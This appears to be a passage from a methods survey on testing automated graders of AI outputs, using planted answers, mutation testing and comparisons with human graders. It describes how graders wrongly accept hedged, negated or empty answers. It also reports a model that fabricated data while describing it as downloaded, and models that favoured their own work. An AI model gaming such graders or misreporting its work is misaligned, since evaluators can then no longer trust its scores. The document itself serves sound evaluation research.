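A model's score can fall under a strict criterion when only the format of its answers has changed. This happened with the retrained Qwen3 models, when a mathematics grader could not parse their unboxed answers. In a small test on one uncompressed model, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the answer, and accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a larger difference than any effect of compression in the study. A compressed model that phrased its answers differently could therefore appear badly damaged under the stricter rule.

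Comparing a model's new text with its old text has the same weakness. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) made models shorten their output. Across six models, 51.9% of responses at the first level of shortening were correct but no longer matched what the model would have written without the limit. Accuracy on classification tasks held up through much heavier shortening. An evaluator who graded by agreement with the original text would have reported a sharp decline.

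The study of the proof assistant contains both kinds of error. Its first faithfulness grader compared each reply with the output of the first tool call only, and it could not handle negation. It gave Qwen 3 32B 83.8% in one configuration, below Llama's 93.8% and Mistral's 94.7%. Shanto and Ramanan read all 47 rejected Qwen replies and found no false claim of success. In 32 of them, Qwen had correctly reported an error but used the word "submitted", and in 8 it had recovered from an error with a later tool call. A corrected grader, which used every tool output and handled negation, gave Qwen 100%. The researchers also checked 151 rejected replies by hand across six sets of runs, and the corrected grader's results matched theirs on 150.

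## Testing graders with answers whose correct grade is known

The researchers who tested the proof assistant found the faults in their first grader by reading the replies it had rejected. Before relying on a grader, evaluators can also look for faults by giving it *planted answers*, which are written or altered so that the correct grade is known in advance. One planted "Not 8 but 6" is enough to show that a grader ignores negation, while finding the same fault in a model's real output could take hundreds of labelled responses.

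### How the test works

The evaluator starts with answers whose correct grade is known, such as reference answers, programs that have passed a full set of tests, or responses that people have checked, and then changes each answer in one controlled way. If the grader accepted the original and rejects the altered version, the change must be the reason (apart from random variation in a model judge). *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) started with 134 programs that a programming contest had accepted. Each mutation changed one place in a program, so a reader could check it against the original line.

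Someone then has to confirm that the change had the intended effect, because rewriting "1912" as "April 1912" does not make an answer wrong, and deleting an unused line does not break a program. For *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, the task authors labelled the altered submissions, and a second person reviewed those labels without relying on the automatic checker's output.

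Finally, the evaluator shuffles the planted answers among real ones, unmarked and in the same format, and counts false acceptances and false rejections separately for each type of planted answer. The table gives one example of each common type for the question "What year did the Titanic sink?", whose reference answer is 1912.

| Type | Planted answer | Correct grade | A grader that gets it wrong |
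|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (no text) | reject | A search for the answer inside the reference, since every text contains the empty text |
| Near-miss value | 1913 | reject | A numerical check that allows a 1% error |
| Another task's answer | 1969 | reject | A check that the answer is a year |
| Right string negated | It was not 1912 | reject | Substring match |
| Several candidates | 1911 or 1912 | reject | Substring match, last number |
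| Sound reasoning, wrong final answer | It sank on its first voyage, in April 1912, so the answer is 1921 | reject | Substring match, or a judge that grades the reasoning |
| Correct answer reworded | Nineteen twelve | accept | Exact match, substring match, last number |

The correct grade for "1911 or 1912" depends on the criterion. Haas and colleagues' rules for SimpleQA Verified count it as not attempted, while the annotators in the FactForm test accepted many answers of this kind. The evaluator has to decide how to grade such answers before planting any, or the test will measure a disagreement about the rules.

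Planted answers should pass through every step that real answers do. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which a judge appeared to find no incorrect answers among 200 responses to trivia questions. This was suspicious because the model that wrote them had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had already read responses in which it settled on a wrong answer. The program that extracted the verdict searched for the word "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains it, so the program recorded every rejection as an acceptance. A single planted wrong answer would have exposed the fault, but only if the evaluator checked the final recorded grade, since the judge's own verdicts were not the problem.

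A planted set is also worth keeping, because a new judge model or a reworded prompt can change the error rates. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on 400 labelled records of agents at work. It stores a digital fingerprint of every judge prompt and uses an automatic test to check that the prompts still match.

### Why the set needs correct answers

A grader that rejects everything gets a perfect result on a test made only of wrong answers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) deals with this by pairing. Each faulty record of an agent's work on a medical records server has a "clean parent", the same record before the researchers inserted one fault. The study credits a judge only for warnings that the fault itself causes, so warnings that the judge also gives on the clean parent earn nothing. If a warning counts as a rejection, the average difference within pairs is

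share of wrong answers rejected − share of correct answers rejected = specificity − (1 − sensitivity) = J.

A judge that rejects everything therefore scores zero, as does one that accepts everything.

The pairing also shows which faults a grader cannot catch. If a judge sees only the agent's final answer, and the fault is in an earlier step that left the answer unchanged, the judge receives identical input for both versions, so a more capable judge would do no better.

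The study of contest programs handled the same problem by excluding cases. Four judges each graded 555 mutants, giving 2,220 verdicts, but the main analysis uses only the 1,507 for which the same judge had scored the original program at 0.5 or higher. In the other third, the judge had marked down a program that the contest accepted, so its low score for the altered version is weak evidence that it noticed the fault. Excluding these cases makes the detection rate easier to interpret, but they are false rejections and should also be reported.

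Unaltered originals are the easiest correct answers to grade, so a good set also includes correct answers in unfamiliar forms. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) illustrates this with a sales report in which North sold 420 and South 380, for a total of 800. The checker should reject a missing report or one that leaves out the regional detail, and accept either a complete table or a chart that presents the same figures. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing model judges, generates such variants automatically. It changes an answer's formatting or wording, which should not affect the grade, and reverses an answer's meaning, which should reverse the grade.

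A grader must also reject a wrong answer for the right reason. *GameEngineBench* (2026), in which agents write code for a networked game, requires the unfinished starting project to fail on the behaviour that the task authors removed. A failure caused by a broken test environment does not count as evidence that the tests work.

### Origins in software testing

The method comes from software engineering. In *error seeding*, which Harlan Mills proposed at IBM in the early 1970s, a manager adds known bugs to a program before testers examine it. If the testers find s of the S seeded bugs, along with n original ones, the estimated number of original bugs is

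n × S / s.

Finding 40 of 50 seeded bugs and 12 original ones suggests that there are 15 original bugs in total and three are still hidden. The estimate assumes that seeded bugs are as easy to find as original ones.

*Mutation testing*, which dates from the same decade, checks a program's tests by running them on altered copies of the program. Each copy, called a mutant, contains one small fault. If the tests still pass, they have a gap. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses a language model to write mutants aimed at such gaps. It keeps the mutants that pass the existing tests, then runs a larger, hidden set of tests to confirm that they are faulty. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies the idea to model judges. It alters the classes, attributes and links in software design diagrams and checks whether the judges notice the changes or lower their scores.

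### Seven faults in a data science project

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) used planted faults to test graders of long, open-ended work. Seven models wrote data science projects based on an undergraduate assignment, and each graded its own work and the others' against a 26-item rubric worth 108 points. Alexander then took one project on earthquakes that ran without errors and scored well, and made seven copies, each with one planted fault. Every model graded the original and each copy three times. The table gives the average scores in percent.

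| Version | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82 | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Data fabricated but described as downloaded | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Latitude adjustment missing from the model, though the paper claims it | 77 | 100 | 77 | 84 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 90 |
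| Wrong main finding in the headline | 82 | 100 | 87 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 92 |
| Tests that check nothing | 80 | 100 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Data credited to the wrong organisation | 83 | 100 | 90 | 91 | 94 | 100 | 91 | 93 |
| Causal claim from a model of association | 85 | 100 | 86 | 91 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Reference to a table that does not exist | 84 | 100 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 |

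Under the rubric, a project with fabricated data scores zero overall. Six graders applied this rule in all three gradings, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave full marks every time, as it did for every other version, so the average score for fabricated data was 14%. If the test had used only the unchanged project, Haiku would have appeared to recognise good work.

None of the other faults lowered the average score below 90%, even when the paper's main finding was wrong. A small drop does not prove that a grader missed the fault, because the rubric limits how much some faults can lower the score. Tests are worth 4 of the 108 points, so deducting all 4 would lower the score by only 3.7 percentage points. The item for cross-references is worth less than 1% of the total. The marks and comments on individual items would show much more clearly than the total score whether a grader had noticed the fault.

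The missing latitude adjustment is a more informative test because the model's description is worth 10 points. GPT-6 Sol lowered its score by 15 points and GPT-6 Luna by 11, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Haiku did not lower theirs. When the headline was wrong, the graders may not have had the correct number to check it against, because they saw the source files and a log of the run but not the finished paper or its figures.

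Claude Opus 5.5 scored three of the faulty copies slightly higher than the original, but differences of that size are within the noise of repeated grading. In the main experiment, the same grader marked each final submission three times, and the scores differed by almost 4 points on average. Only 12% of submissions received the same score each time. Writers in the experiment revised their projects twice after receiving feedback, and 51% of the score changes after the second revision were smaller than this variation.

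All seven faults were in one project, so the table does not show how often graders detect fabricated data in general. Other evidence suggests that Haiku's failure was not limited to that project. Of the 21 first submissions Haiku wrote, 15 received zero because it had generated data and presented them as real. GPT-6 Sol gave the 21 submissions an average of 0%, Opus 5.5 gave them 2% and Haiku gave them 54%. Haiku also erred in the other direction, scoring four first submissions by other models at zero when none of the other six graders did.

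In general, models scored their own final submissions about 9 points higher than the other six graders did. The gap was 37 points for Haiku and 23 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored their own work 7 and 3 points lower. These figures mix favouritism with general leniency, because the models with large positive gaps also tended to give everyone high scores, and those with negative gaps were strict with everyone.

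Alexander also had the models mark 56 real student projects on 22 rubric items worth 100 points, and compared the results with the marks from human teaching assistants. In this comparison, the models had no log of the code running. Gemini had the smallest average error, at 13.9 points, and Haiku's was nearly the same at 14.0. On average, GPT-6 Sol marked 48.1 points below the human marks and Opus 5.5 marked 41.2 below. Haiku was the only grader that accepted fabricated data, yet average error alone would rank it among the best. The correlations give a different order, with Opus 5.5 highest at 0.74 and Haiku lowest at 0.46. A generous grader can match the average human mark without being able to tell good projects from bad ones.

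### Unfinished code and another task's code

Evaluators can also obtain wrong answers without writing them. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) did this in *AfterVibe* to test two graders of computer code. Their system writes a specification from a conversation in which a programmer directed a coding model. Another model then rebuilds the code from the specification alone. A model-based grader checks the rebuilt code against conditions drawn from the original session, such as whether the program counts failed reads separately from failed deletes. A test-based grader runs the commands the programmer had used to test the code.

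To check the graders, Paltenghi and Chandra gave them the correct code for 72 tasks and three kinds of code that should fail. The first was the project as it stood before the programmer's change. The second was a partial version, in which a language model had removed about half of the edited sections while keeping the code syntactically valid. For the third, they shuffled the correct code among the tasks so that each task received the code for another.

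| Code | Condition-based grader accepts | Test-based grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Half of the change removed | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Before the change | 0% | 58.0% |
| Another task's code | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The condition-based grader accepted code written for a different task in only 1 of 70 cases, while the test-based grader accepted it about half the time. Many of the test commands existed before the change and check only that the project still builds, so unrelated code can pass them. AfterVibe's overall score nonetheless gives the test-based grader three of its six points and the condition-based grader two.

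The two graders perform similarly on partial code, but these results are harder to interpret. An acceptance rate of 47% is a serious weakness if the removed sections contained essential behaviour. Some of those sections may have been incidental, however, so the remaining code could still have met the requirements. The other two controls are easier to interpret because code from before the change cannot include it.

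The first row shows 100% because the researchers kept only tasks whose correct code passed both graders. They began with 81 tasks for which both graders returned a verdict on the correct code, and kept 72. The other nine failed because of problems with the grading, such as a test command that needed software the test environment lacked. At least one grader therefore rejected correct code on about 11% of the original 81 tasks.

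### Negated, hedged and empty answers

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested string rules on the kinds of answer they handle worst. The rules graded answers to bioinformatics problems from Anthropic's BioMysteryBench by looking for particular names, identifiers or number ranges in the model's answer line. Kassis wrote 32 wrong answers to see whether the rules would accept them. Some put "not" before the right label, some gave the right label alongside an alternative, and others added extra identifiers or gave numbers outside the range. Another 17 answers were correct but phrased in various ways.

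The stricter version of the rules rejects any answer that contains a negation, an alternative or a slash, or more than 15 words.

| Rules | Wrong answers rejected, of 32 | Correct answers accepted, of 17 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 16 | 16 | 0.44 |
| Strict | 31 | 16 | 0.91 |

The default rules accepted half of the wrong answers, but switching to the strict rules did not change any scores in the real experiment. The default rules had accepted 223 real answers, and evidently none of them relied on hedging or negation. The prompt had asked for one final line in a fixed format, which probably discouraged both. Kassis could therefore keep the existing scores, but the default rules could still accept wrong answers from a model that hedges more. The strict rules would reject a correct answer that adds "not" to rule out a common confusion.

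A larger set of 313 test answers, built from the keys of the 60 problems in the experiment, revealed two faults. One rule matched sample names only in a form that the clean-up step had already changed, so it rejected correct answers. Another, meant to match a type of DNA sequence called LINE, also accepted "LINE-2". Fixing both changed only a few scores and moved the main comparison from −9.4 to −10.0 points. Invented examples of each general type could not have revealed these faults, because the faults were in individual answer keys.

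In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested the model gpt-oss-20b as a judge that compares answers with a reference. It graded 473 constructed cases on three science and mathematics benchmarks, using the same prompt and code as for the real results.

| Constructed cases | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, including changes of notation, spacing and punctuation | 197 | 0 |
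| Wrong answers, including numbers off by one | 176 | 0 |
| Empty answers | 100 | 3 accepted |

The judge's only errors were accepting three empty answers. These errors could not have affected the reported results, because no proof that the system certified had an empty final answer, and the program that loads the results marks empty answers wrong anyway. Similar errors could affect results from other graders, since some model judges have accepted answers with no content.

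Sullutrone and colleagues found that their judges accepted between 97.1% and 98.6% of the explanations that real systems gave for unanswerable questions. This could have meant either that the explanations were good or that the judges were lenient. To find out which, they also had the judges grade a generic sentence about missing information.

Gupta and colleagues' constructed cases cover simple differences well but leave out some of the hard ones. The judge is instructed to reject incompatible alternatives, but none of the listed types tests a response that offers several candidates, and none includes paraphrased explanations. The researchers also checked the judge on 105 real answers to the science questions. Simple rules could match 72 of these to one of the printed options, and the judge agreed with the answer key on all 72. The rules could not settle the other 33, which were free-form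 answers, the kind for which a model judge is most useful.

### How many planted answers are enough

A grader that rejects every planted wrong answer may still accept some of those it has not seen. If its true false acceptance rate is r, the chance that it rejects all n independently chosen wrong answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

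Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a grader accepts none of 30 planted wrong answers, its true false-acceptance rate could still be about 10%. If it accepts none of 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

Testing a grader on only a few known answers leaves its error rate uncertain. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, tested its checker on six valid programs and eight invalid ones, and the checker graded all fourteen correctly. The invalid programs included one that stopped after one step of a calculation and one that left out a required result. The paper notes that these tests do not estimate a false acceptance rate for the whole benchmark. In EngiWorld, the checker rejected all 21 empty submissions and accepted 85 valid alternative solutions.

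| Wrong answers, none accepted | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (Accelerate Bench) | 38% | 31% |
| 21 (EngiWorld) | 14% | 13% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 176 (Gupta and colleagues, non-empty) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

These limits hold only if the planted answers are independent examples of the kind of error being tested. A fixed program that rejects one empty submission will probably reject the other 20, so repeating the case adds little. Accelerate Bench used eight different programs but chose them to exercise particular checks. Kassis found no hedges among 223 accepted answers, which would suggest a rate below about 1.3% if they were independent. But those answers came from repeated attempts at the same 60 problems, so the true limit is higher.

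The rule also applies separately to each type. An evaluator who spreads 300 planted answers evenly over ten types has 30 of each, and can rule out only acceptance rates above about 10% for each type. Language models make larger sets practical. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has 2,092 items with one planted error each, divided equally among four types. If a judge caught all 523 errors of one type, the limit for that type would be about 0.6%. If a grader accepts any planted answers, the rule of three no longer applies, and the evaluator needs an ordinary confidence interval instead. Three acceptances in 100, as for Gupta and colleagues' empty answers, are consistent with a true rate between about 0.6% and 8.5%.

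The false acceptance rate on a planted set is not yet the rate on a model's real output. That depends on how common each type is:

false acceptance rate = sum over types of (share of the model's wrong answers × acceptance rate for that type).

The rise from 10% to 50% in the earlier worked example would occur if the substring search accepted every hedge and no other wrong answers, and hedges grew from a tenth of the model's wrong answers to half. Planted answers can show how often the grader accepts each type of wrong answer, but someone still has to read a sample of each model's wrong answers to find what share of them each type makes up. The acceptance rates can be used to correct a score only once those shares are known.

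### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The main weakness of planted answers is the assumption, shared with error seeding, that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones. People tend to plant errors they have already thought of, and the grader's designers have often thought of the same ones.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a scoring system that decides whether to release or withhold an answer computed from a database. The researchers took correct answers and planted 60 errors of each of eight kinds from a checklist, such as using the wrong time period or the wrong kind of total. When an error changed the database query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the wrong result.

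The system withheld every planted error that fixed rules were meant to catch, and 70% to 90% of those that a model judge was meant to catch. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. The researchers conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how well a system detects real ones, and that evaluators should report both figures.

The system also withheld about a third to two fifths of the unaltered answers, which were correct. It withheld 43.7% of the answers with real errors, which is not much higher, though the two groups came from different questions and may not be directly comparable. Among answers whose unaltered version the system would have released, it withheld 70.3% to 91.4% of those altered with errors meant for the judge. The judge detected 58 planted errors in totals or averages, but the system still released 11 of those answers because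 good marks on the other checks outweighed the judge's warning.

One partial remedy is to vary how obvious the errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers, spreading them over three copies of each paper so that no copy had an unusual number of errors. A reviewer that catches only the blatant errors would score well on an easy test but poorly on this one. The study warns that its mix of errors may differ from the mix in real papers.

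A better approach is to base the planted errors on real failures. *Mubric* (2026) starts with pairs of responses in which one is known to be worse. A language model lists what is wrong with the worse response, groups the defects that recur and turns each group into an instruction for altering other responses. One instruction is to keep the final answer but insert an invalid step into the reasoning. Evaluators can do the same with checked mistakes from the model they plan to test, which makes the planted errors more like the ones the grader will encounter. Evaluators can also ask a model to cheat. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) told agents to answer biology questions from prior knowledge without looking at the data, and removed problems that the agents could reliably solve this way.

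Collected failures include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so they omit any error that convinces both the grader and the person checking it. This can make the grader's measured detection rate too high. The rate will probably be too low on mutants chosen because they pass the existing tests, since these are harder to catch than most natural bugs.

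## Automated graders compared with human graders

Answers a model gives in ordinary use do not come with a known grade, as planted answers do, so the usual way to check a grader on them is to have people grade the same answers and measure how often the grader agrees with them. This rate should be compared with how often two people agree when they grade the answers separately. If experts agree with each other on 71% of cases, a grader that agrees with them on 66% does nearly as well as another expert would. If experts agree with each other on 99.8% of cases, a grader that agrees with them on 96% does clearly worse than another expert would.

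### Short answers and clear categories

Agreement is highest when a question has a short answer and every grader can see the reference. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tests methods of detecting false statements, which required thousands of labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the labels by comparing answers with references from five datasets of mathematics, factual questions and reading comprehension. Two people then labelled 400 of the answers without seeing the model's grades. The sample held 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers per dataset for each of two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

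The two human graders agreed on 97.5% of the answers (Cohen's kappa 0.95). The automated grader agreed with one of them on 98.8% (kappa 0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (kappa 0.93), so it agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other. All three used the same reference answers, so an error in those answers would have misled them equally.

Agreement can also be high without a reference if the categories are easy to tell apart. *REALITYTEST* (2026) measures whether chatbots admit to being AI when a user asks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classifies each response as open disclosure, evasion or a claim to be human, and its kappa against human labels was 0.895 on 305 responses.

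### A single rubric against elaborate pipelines

Grading essays and research tasks takes more judgment. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of having a language model score open-ended work. The simplest puts the task, the scoring scale and the response into one prompt. Three others have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, split it into weighted subcriteria, or check a list of required items one at a time. The fifth uses DSPy, a program that searches automatically for a better prompt.

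Experts had already scored all the material: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score as a percentage of the scale. A dash means RAND did not report that combination.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
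| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Weighted subcriteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| One item at a time | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Automatic prompt search | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric had the lowest error in three columns and was within the noise of the lowest in the fourth. Its best-known result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from a comparison with two weaker graders (GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading), not with the elaborate methods. Smaller models sometimes did better with one item at a time, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%.

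Some of the elaborate methods may have failed for mechanical reasons. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% on the harmful requests, and with automatic prompt search, four had errors of exactly 18.8% on the DNA orders. Different models rarely have the same error unless they all give nearly every response the same score or a program fills in a default when it can't read the output. Dev and colleagues suggest instead that the extra detail added noise and that the prompt search overfitted to artificial examples. Either explanation is a reason to test a complicated pipeline against a plain prompt, but not evidence that a detailed rubric is worse in itself.

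RAND also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1 with the single rubric was closer to the expert scores than the non-experts were, by 3 points on essays and 1.5 points on biology. Only the essay difference was statistically significant, and with three people per task, both figures depend heavily on which people were chosen. RAND estimates that the model cost less than a thousandth as much. The pilot supports replacing non-expert graders on tasks like these, but it can't show that a model could replace the experts, because their scores were the standard for comparison.

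### An exam that two people marked

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with trained human graders on 570 students' programming work in a computer vision exam. Two of 20 graders had independently marked each student's work, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The researchers treated the average of the two marks as the correct score and tested 171 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, was off by 1.64 points.

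The comparison of 1.64 with 2.61 favours the machine, as the researchers acknowledge, because averaging two marks cancels part of their error. Let the two people's errors be e₁ and e₂, independent and equally likely to fall on either side. Then

gap between the two people = |e₁ − e₂|,

error of a perfect machine against their average = |e₁ + e₂| / 2.

Suppose two human graders differ by 2.61 points on average, and a machine is scored against the mean of their marks. That mean is off from the true mark by half as much on average, so a machine that always gave the true mark would still show an error of about 1.3 points. A third, equally accurate human grader would show an error of about 2.61 × √(3/4), or 2.26 points, if the errors follow a normal distribution. A machine with an error between 2.26 and 2.61 points would therefore appear to beat the human graders even though it was slightly less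 accurate than one of them.

GPT-5.5 with the neutral prompt falls in that range, at 2.43. Habibullah and colleagues retested the leading combinations with a paired comparison that treats the model as a third rater. GPT-5.5 matched a human grader, and Gemini 3 Flash was still better than one, by 0.54 points (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71).

The human figure is an average across pairs of graders. The most consistent pair differed by 0.85 points and the least consistent by 3.55, so the reliability of a student's mark depended on which pair graded it.

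The models' grades depended just as heavily on the prompt. The researchers added a short preamble telling the model to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Of 17 models with downloadable weights, 14 then had errors of 8 points or more, and three gave almost every student zero. Mistral Small's error stayed at 25 points when the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the other two sentences, so the error came from those instructions rather than the tone. In two runs that the researchers annotated by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions graded zero had a written explanation that listed partial credit.

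The commercial models lost some accuracy under the harsh preamble, with GPT-5.5's error rising from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On a second exam, in machine learning with 1,038 students, the same preamble improved seven of the 17 open models, because they had been marking too generously and the harsh wording offset this. A model's error on one exam did not predict its error on the other (the correlation was −0.07). An agreement figure therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and task for which it was measured. After further training on about 3,900 graded examples from the two exams, five small models matched or outperformed a human grader and lost nearly all of their sensitivity to harsh wording.

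### Benchmarks that experts grade

How often experts agree depends on what they are judging. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of work from many occupations, experts rank unlabelled pieces of work by quality, and each comparison takes over an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are 0.42 and 0.32.

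*MKA* (2026) also covers professional tasks, but its raters marked each criterion separately as passed or failed. Pairs of raters agreed on 99.8% of these verdicts, and the automated grader agreed with raters on 96.2% (kappa 0.911). *MKA* describes this as 96.4% of the human level. Measured by disagreement, the automated grader differed from raters on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% rate between raters.

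*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used partial credit to grade business cases. Two human graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other on 46.7% of the answers they both graded, and the automated grader's scores were within ten points of a human's on 40%. The automated grader was also 6.4 points more lenient on average, which would raise a model's published score even if the grader ranked every answer correctly.

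The largest set of repeated expert grades comes from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's medical response meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of the judgments were "met", two physicians would agree by chance about 65% of the time, so the observed agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37.

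HealthBench scores its graders by *macro F1*, the average of the F1 for "met" verdicts and the F1 for "not met" verdicts, so a grader gains little by marking everything "met". Its original grader, GPT-4.1, scores 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians measured against one another.

A machine can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine. Let h be the share of cases on which a physician gives the majority view, and m the machine's share. If their departures from it are independent, then

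agreement = m × h + (1 − m)(1 − h).

If each physician independently gives the majority view on 87% of cases (h = 87%), two physicians agree on 77% of cases, close to the agreement rate in HealthBench. An automated grader that always gave the majority view would agree with each physician on 87% of cases. It would be more predictable than any single physician, but it would be wrong whenever the majority was wrong.

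Physician-level agreement also does not make two graders interchangeable. *MeditronFO* regraded gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published scores. The new score was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's on one part of HealthBench. On the full benchmark and its hard subset, the model scored higher with little reasoning than OpenAI had reported for it with a lot of reasoning. No single correction could remove both differences, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

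### How high agreement can mislead

Unbalanced samples are the simplest problem. Suppose people judge 900 of 1,000 answers correct and 100 wrong, and three graders mark the same answers.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted, of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half the wrong answers | 900 | 50 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
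| Errs on 5% of each kind | 855 | 5 | 95% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The top two graders both agree with people 95% of the time, but one of them accepts half of the wrong answers. If a weaker model gets only 50% of its answers right, that grader gives it a score of 75%, while the other gives it 50%.

Evaluators often respond by balancing the sample, which can make matters worse if they balance it on the grader's own verdicts. Suppose an evaluator samples 50 of the 950 answers that the grader in the top row accepted and all 50 that it rejected. People would confirm about 47 of the first group and all of the second. Agreement would be 97% and kappa about 0.95, even though the grader accepts half of the wrong answers. Weighting each group by its real size corrects this, because the roughly 5% of accepted answers that are wrong then count as 50 of the 950,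 which is half of all the wrong answers. Chauhan and colleagues probably balanced their sample this way, since they had no human labels when they drew it. The distortion is small on hard datasets, where models get about half of the questions wrong.

Average agreement can also hide poor grading of one model, such as the one whose correct answers Fiedler's judge often rejected. A grader that agrees with people on 98% of the answers from four models but only 80% of those from a fifth still averages 94.4%. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, compared human and automated scores separately for each system, which is the right way to check for this, and found strong correlations for all of them.

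Correlation does not measure leniency, however, because a grader that adds ten points to every mark still correlates perfectly with the original marks. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), AI tools typically give higher marks than people do, but two of the graders in Alexander's study were far stricter than the teaching assistants.

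The hardest errors to find are those that human and automated graders share. Suppose a human grader and an automated grader each accept 20 of 100 wrong answers. They agree on about 68 of the answers if their mistakes are independent, and on all 100 if they both accept the same 20. Each grader's false acceptance rate is 20% in either case, but agreement is highest when the automated grader can't help find the human's mistakes.

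### When the judge sees the working

A judge's grade can depend on material other than the answer. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a system in which five AI agents plan, search, draft and check answers to questions about Korean policy reports. They compared it with a simple system that finds passages and answers in one step. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, received each system's intermediate steps along with its answer, and scored correctness from 0 to 2.

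Two versions of the five-agent system returned identical answers to all 100 questions. The only difference was that one version's record included a report from the agent that checks the claims. On the 90 questions that had an answer in the reports, the judge's scores averaged 1.544 for that version and 1.500 for the other. Across all 100 questions, the two versions received the same score on 95, and the version with the extra report scored higher on the other five. If each of those five were equally likely to favour either version, all five would favour the same one about 6% of the time. The researchers also did not measure how much the judge's scores vary on identical material, so chance could explain some of the difference.

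A larger check gave a similar result. The researchers regraded the main comparison without the intermediate steps or the systems' source lists. In the first run, the five-agent system's average fell from 1.530 to 1.370 and the simple system's fell from 1.380 to 1.370, which eliminated a lead of 0.15. Over three runs, the lead went from 0.060 to −0.010, and both intervals included zero. The regrading also used a different server, so the visible steps may not account for the whole change. Showing the grader an agent's steps makes sense when evaluating its process, but the steps are a source of error when a benchmark evaluates answers.

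Six human reviewers graded one run without knowing which system had written which answer. The automated judge agreed with them on 65.6% of correctness scores (weighted kappa 0.520), while they agreed with each other on 50.8% (0.354). These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different mixtures of questions. All six reviewers graded the same ten questions, which supply most of the pairs of human grades, and five of the ten had no answer in the reports. Unanswerable questions therefore make up 160 of the 480 comparisons between humans, but only 80 of the 480 comparisons with the judge. One reviewer had also at first misunderstood how to grade unanswerable questions.

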